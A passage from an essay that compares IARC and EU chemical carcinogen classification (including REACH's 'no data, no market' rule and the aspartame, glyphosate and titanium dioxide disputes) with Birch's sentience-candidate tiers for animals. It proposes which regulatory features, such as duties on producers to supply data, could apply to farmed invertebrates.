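IARC's experts make no recommendations about law, so their groups have consequences only when others act on them. California, for example, uses the groups to help decide which chemicals need a cancer warning. National Law Review's *IARC PFAS Findings Will Influence Litigation and EPA Challenges* predicted that the PFOA decision would affect American lawsuits over contamination.

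The European Union's regulation on classification, labelling and packaging sorts carcinogens into categories 1A, 1B and 2, and EU law attaches duties to these categories. REACH, a regulation that took effect in 2007, governs how companies register chemicals and when authorities can restrict them or demand more information.

| Status in EU law | Meaning | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1A | Known human carcinogen, mostly on evidence from people | A warning that it may cause cancer, limits on sale to the public, and a duty on employers to replace it where technically possible |
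| Category 1B | Presumed human carcinogen, mostly on evidence from animals | Largely the same |
| Category 2 | Suspected human carcinogen | A weaker warning and fewer restrictions |
| REACH candidate list | Substance of very high concern, because of cancer or another serious hazard | Suppliers must disclose it in products above a set concentration, and companies may later need permission to use it |
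| Substance evaluation | Authorities suspect a risk and need to clarify it | Companies may have to provide new studies by a deadline |

The candidate list resembles Birch's sentience candidates mainly in name. A chemical on the list has already met a demanding legal test, and "candidate" means that companies may eventually need authorisation to use the chemical. PFOA joined the list in 2013 because it harms reproduction and persists in the environment and in living things. IARC placed it in Group 1 ten years later.

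Substance evaluation is a much closer match for investigation priorities. Authorities publish a rolling list of chemicals to evaluate, and a national agency takes responsibility for each one. The agency normally has 12 months to decide whether it needs more information. If it does, the companies that registered the chemical must supply that information.

A rule known as "no data, no market" underlies all these tiers. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally cannot sell it in the EU without registering it and supplying safety data, so missing data is at least partly the company's problem. Larger quantities require more data. Registration does not prove that a chemical is safe, or even that anyone has tested whether it causes cancer, and authorities have found many submissions incomplete.

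### Mapping the tiers onto animals

If we compare only the strength of the evidence, the tiers line up roughly as follows:

| Cancer tier | Closest match among animals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 or category 1A | Mammals | Few people seriously doubt that they are sentient |
| Group 2A or category 1B | Octopuses and crabs | Several kinds of evidence agree, but doubt remains |
| Group 2B or category 2 | Spiders | Some evidence is suggestive |
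| Group 3 | Snails, and animals nobody has studied | The evidence is too thin or inconclusive |

Spiders and snails are both investigation priorities, so that category spans two of IARC's groups.

IARC's rules also offer some support for Birch's treatment of untested insects. IARC can place an agent in Group 2A if there is strong evidence that it works in the same way as an agent already in Group 1 or 2A. Birch reasons similarly when he counts beetles as candidates because they share a central complex with bees. But such evidence cannot by itself put an agent in Group 1, and Birch's argument depends on whether a beetle's central complex does the same job as a bee's.

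The comparison fails most seriously because doctors can eventually observe cancer, whereas there is no agreed test for sentience. Researchers can follow people for decades, count the tumours and find that an earlier classification was wrong, as they did with coffee. They can also learn which effects in rats tend to predict cancer in people, which is why PFOA could reach Group 1 without sufficient evidence in people. Nobody can check afterwards whether a boiled crab suffered, so even if better experiments persuade every assessor to promote an animal, their agreement would not confirm the result as a tumour count would.

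Unlike IARC's labels, Birch's also apply to possible victims of harm rather than possible causes. Workers who read a warning on a solvent know what to avoid, but a farmer who learns that crabs are sentience candidates still does not know which practices hurt them. Restrictions that follow automatically from a chemical's category may therefore have no useful equivalent for animals.

People harmed by chemicals can also complain. Workers who develop cancer can sue, campaign and take part in studies, and their medical records may reveal a pattern. A shopper worried about a sweetener can buy something else. Fly larvae can do none of this, so officials face less pressure to finish an investigation. Deadlines and duties to supply data therefore matter more for animals than for chemicals.

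### Confusion, lawsuits and backlogs

In July 2023, IARC's experts put the sweetener aspartame in Group 2B because of limited evidence linking it to liver cancer. On the same day, a separate committee that advises the World Health Organization on food additives left the acceptable daily intake unchanged at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than nine to fourteen cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed it. The findings were compatible because one concerned hazard and the other risk, but people understandably found them confusing.

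Headlines can leave out the caution in a label. When IARC's experts put very hot drinks in Group 2A in 2016, Fortune ran a Reuters story headlined *Coffee Only Causes Cancer If It's Very Hot, WHO Says* (2016), which omitted the "probably" in the group's label. "Sentience candidate" doesn't contain that word, but headlines could still report that candidates are sentient. An official announcing that beetles are candidates should therefore say in the same sentence what will happen next. "Ministers will consider how to kill farmed beetles more humanely" is harder to misread than "beetles may be sentient".

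Companies have more reason to fight a classification when it could cost them money. IARC's experts put the weedkiller glyphosate in Group 2A in 2015. Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. IARC's experts had relied on public studies, including research on commercial weedkillers, while the European assessors also used unpublished industry studies and concentrated on glyphosate itself. The manufacturer attacked IARC's decision, and its present owner, Bayer, has since spent billions of dollars settling lawsuits. In 2024, the scientists who set IARC's priorities saw no evidence to justify changing the classification.

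Unpublished farm records could cause the same problem. If a shrimp company showed mortality figures to one panel but not another, and the panels disagreed, outsiders could not tell why. IARC considers industry studies only if enough information is public for independent experts to judge them, and a sentience panel should adopt the same rule.

In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a carcinogen when inhaled. The EU put certain powders in category 2, and companies sued. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification, partly because the scientific advisers had misjudged the density of the particles when they interpreted a key study on rats. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025.

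Even without lawsuits, classification is slow. Berrington de González and colleagues report that by 2024, IARC's experts had not evaluated a pesticide since 2015 and had a backlog of 19 high-priority recommendations for pesticides. A working group evaluated three pesticides in November 2025. IARC aims to publish each full review about nine months after the meeting, but expects the one on cannabis to take 12 to 16 months. After the cannabis meeting in November 2026, the next meeting IARC had announced was for October 2027.

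Sentience assessors would have fewer cases to review, but far less money and fewer specialists. They could follow IARC in publishing a short summary soon after each meeting, so officials do not have to wait for the full review.

### Which features to borrow

Of the features that sentience assessments could borrow from these systems, additional tiers would help least. The EU distinguishes known carcinogens from presumed ones, but companies have largely the same duties for both. A new tier for "probable" sentience candidates would help only if officials had to do something different for the animals in it. Otherwise it would add another boundary to argue about. Assessors could convey the same information by publishing a separate rating for each kind of evidence, as IARC's experts do.

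IARC's experts can also add a note to a Group 3 classification when good evidence suggests that an agent does not cause cancer. The 2021 review made a similar distinction between "unlikely" and "unknown" sentience. For animals, such a note would show funders where more research is unlikely to help.

Fixed triggers would be more useful, provided they require officials to follow a procedure rather than impose a particular ban. For example, classifying an animal as a sentience candidate could require a minister to put possible precautions to a public process within a year. An automatic ban would act faster, but companies would then fight every classification to prevent the ban, and assessors would be under pressure to leave animals out. The ban might also be the wrong precaution, since the classification does not show which practices cause suffering.

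The best feature to borrow is the producers' duty to supply data. A rule of "no data, no market" would reverse companies' incentive to avoid studying their animals. Birch's licence is a step in this direction, but it covers only new operations. REACH also covered chemicals that were already on sale. Companies had to register the chemicals they sold in the largest quantities by 2010 and those they sold in the smallest by 2018. A government could likewise start with the biggest shrimp and insect farms, give smaller ones longer, and apply the same rule to importers.

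The law would have to list the studies it requires. No company can prove that larvae do or do not feel pain, so a demand for proof would either close every farm or exempt them all. But a company can pay an independent laboratory to measure how quickly its grinder kills larvae, which conditions they prefer and whether they tend their wounds. Some of these studies could harm the animals, so a law on farmed invertebrates should follow REACH, which makes companies share the results of tests on vertebrates and run new tests only as a last resort.

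Such a duty would not cover animals that nobody sells, including the trillions of insects exposed to pesticides. For those insects, the duty could fall on pesticide manufacturers, who must already test a product's toxicity to honeybees before selling it in the EU. Regulators could ask the manufacturers to report how long the insects take to die as well as how many do.
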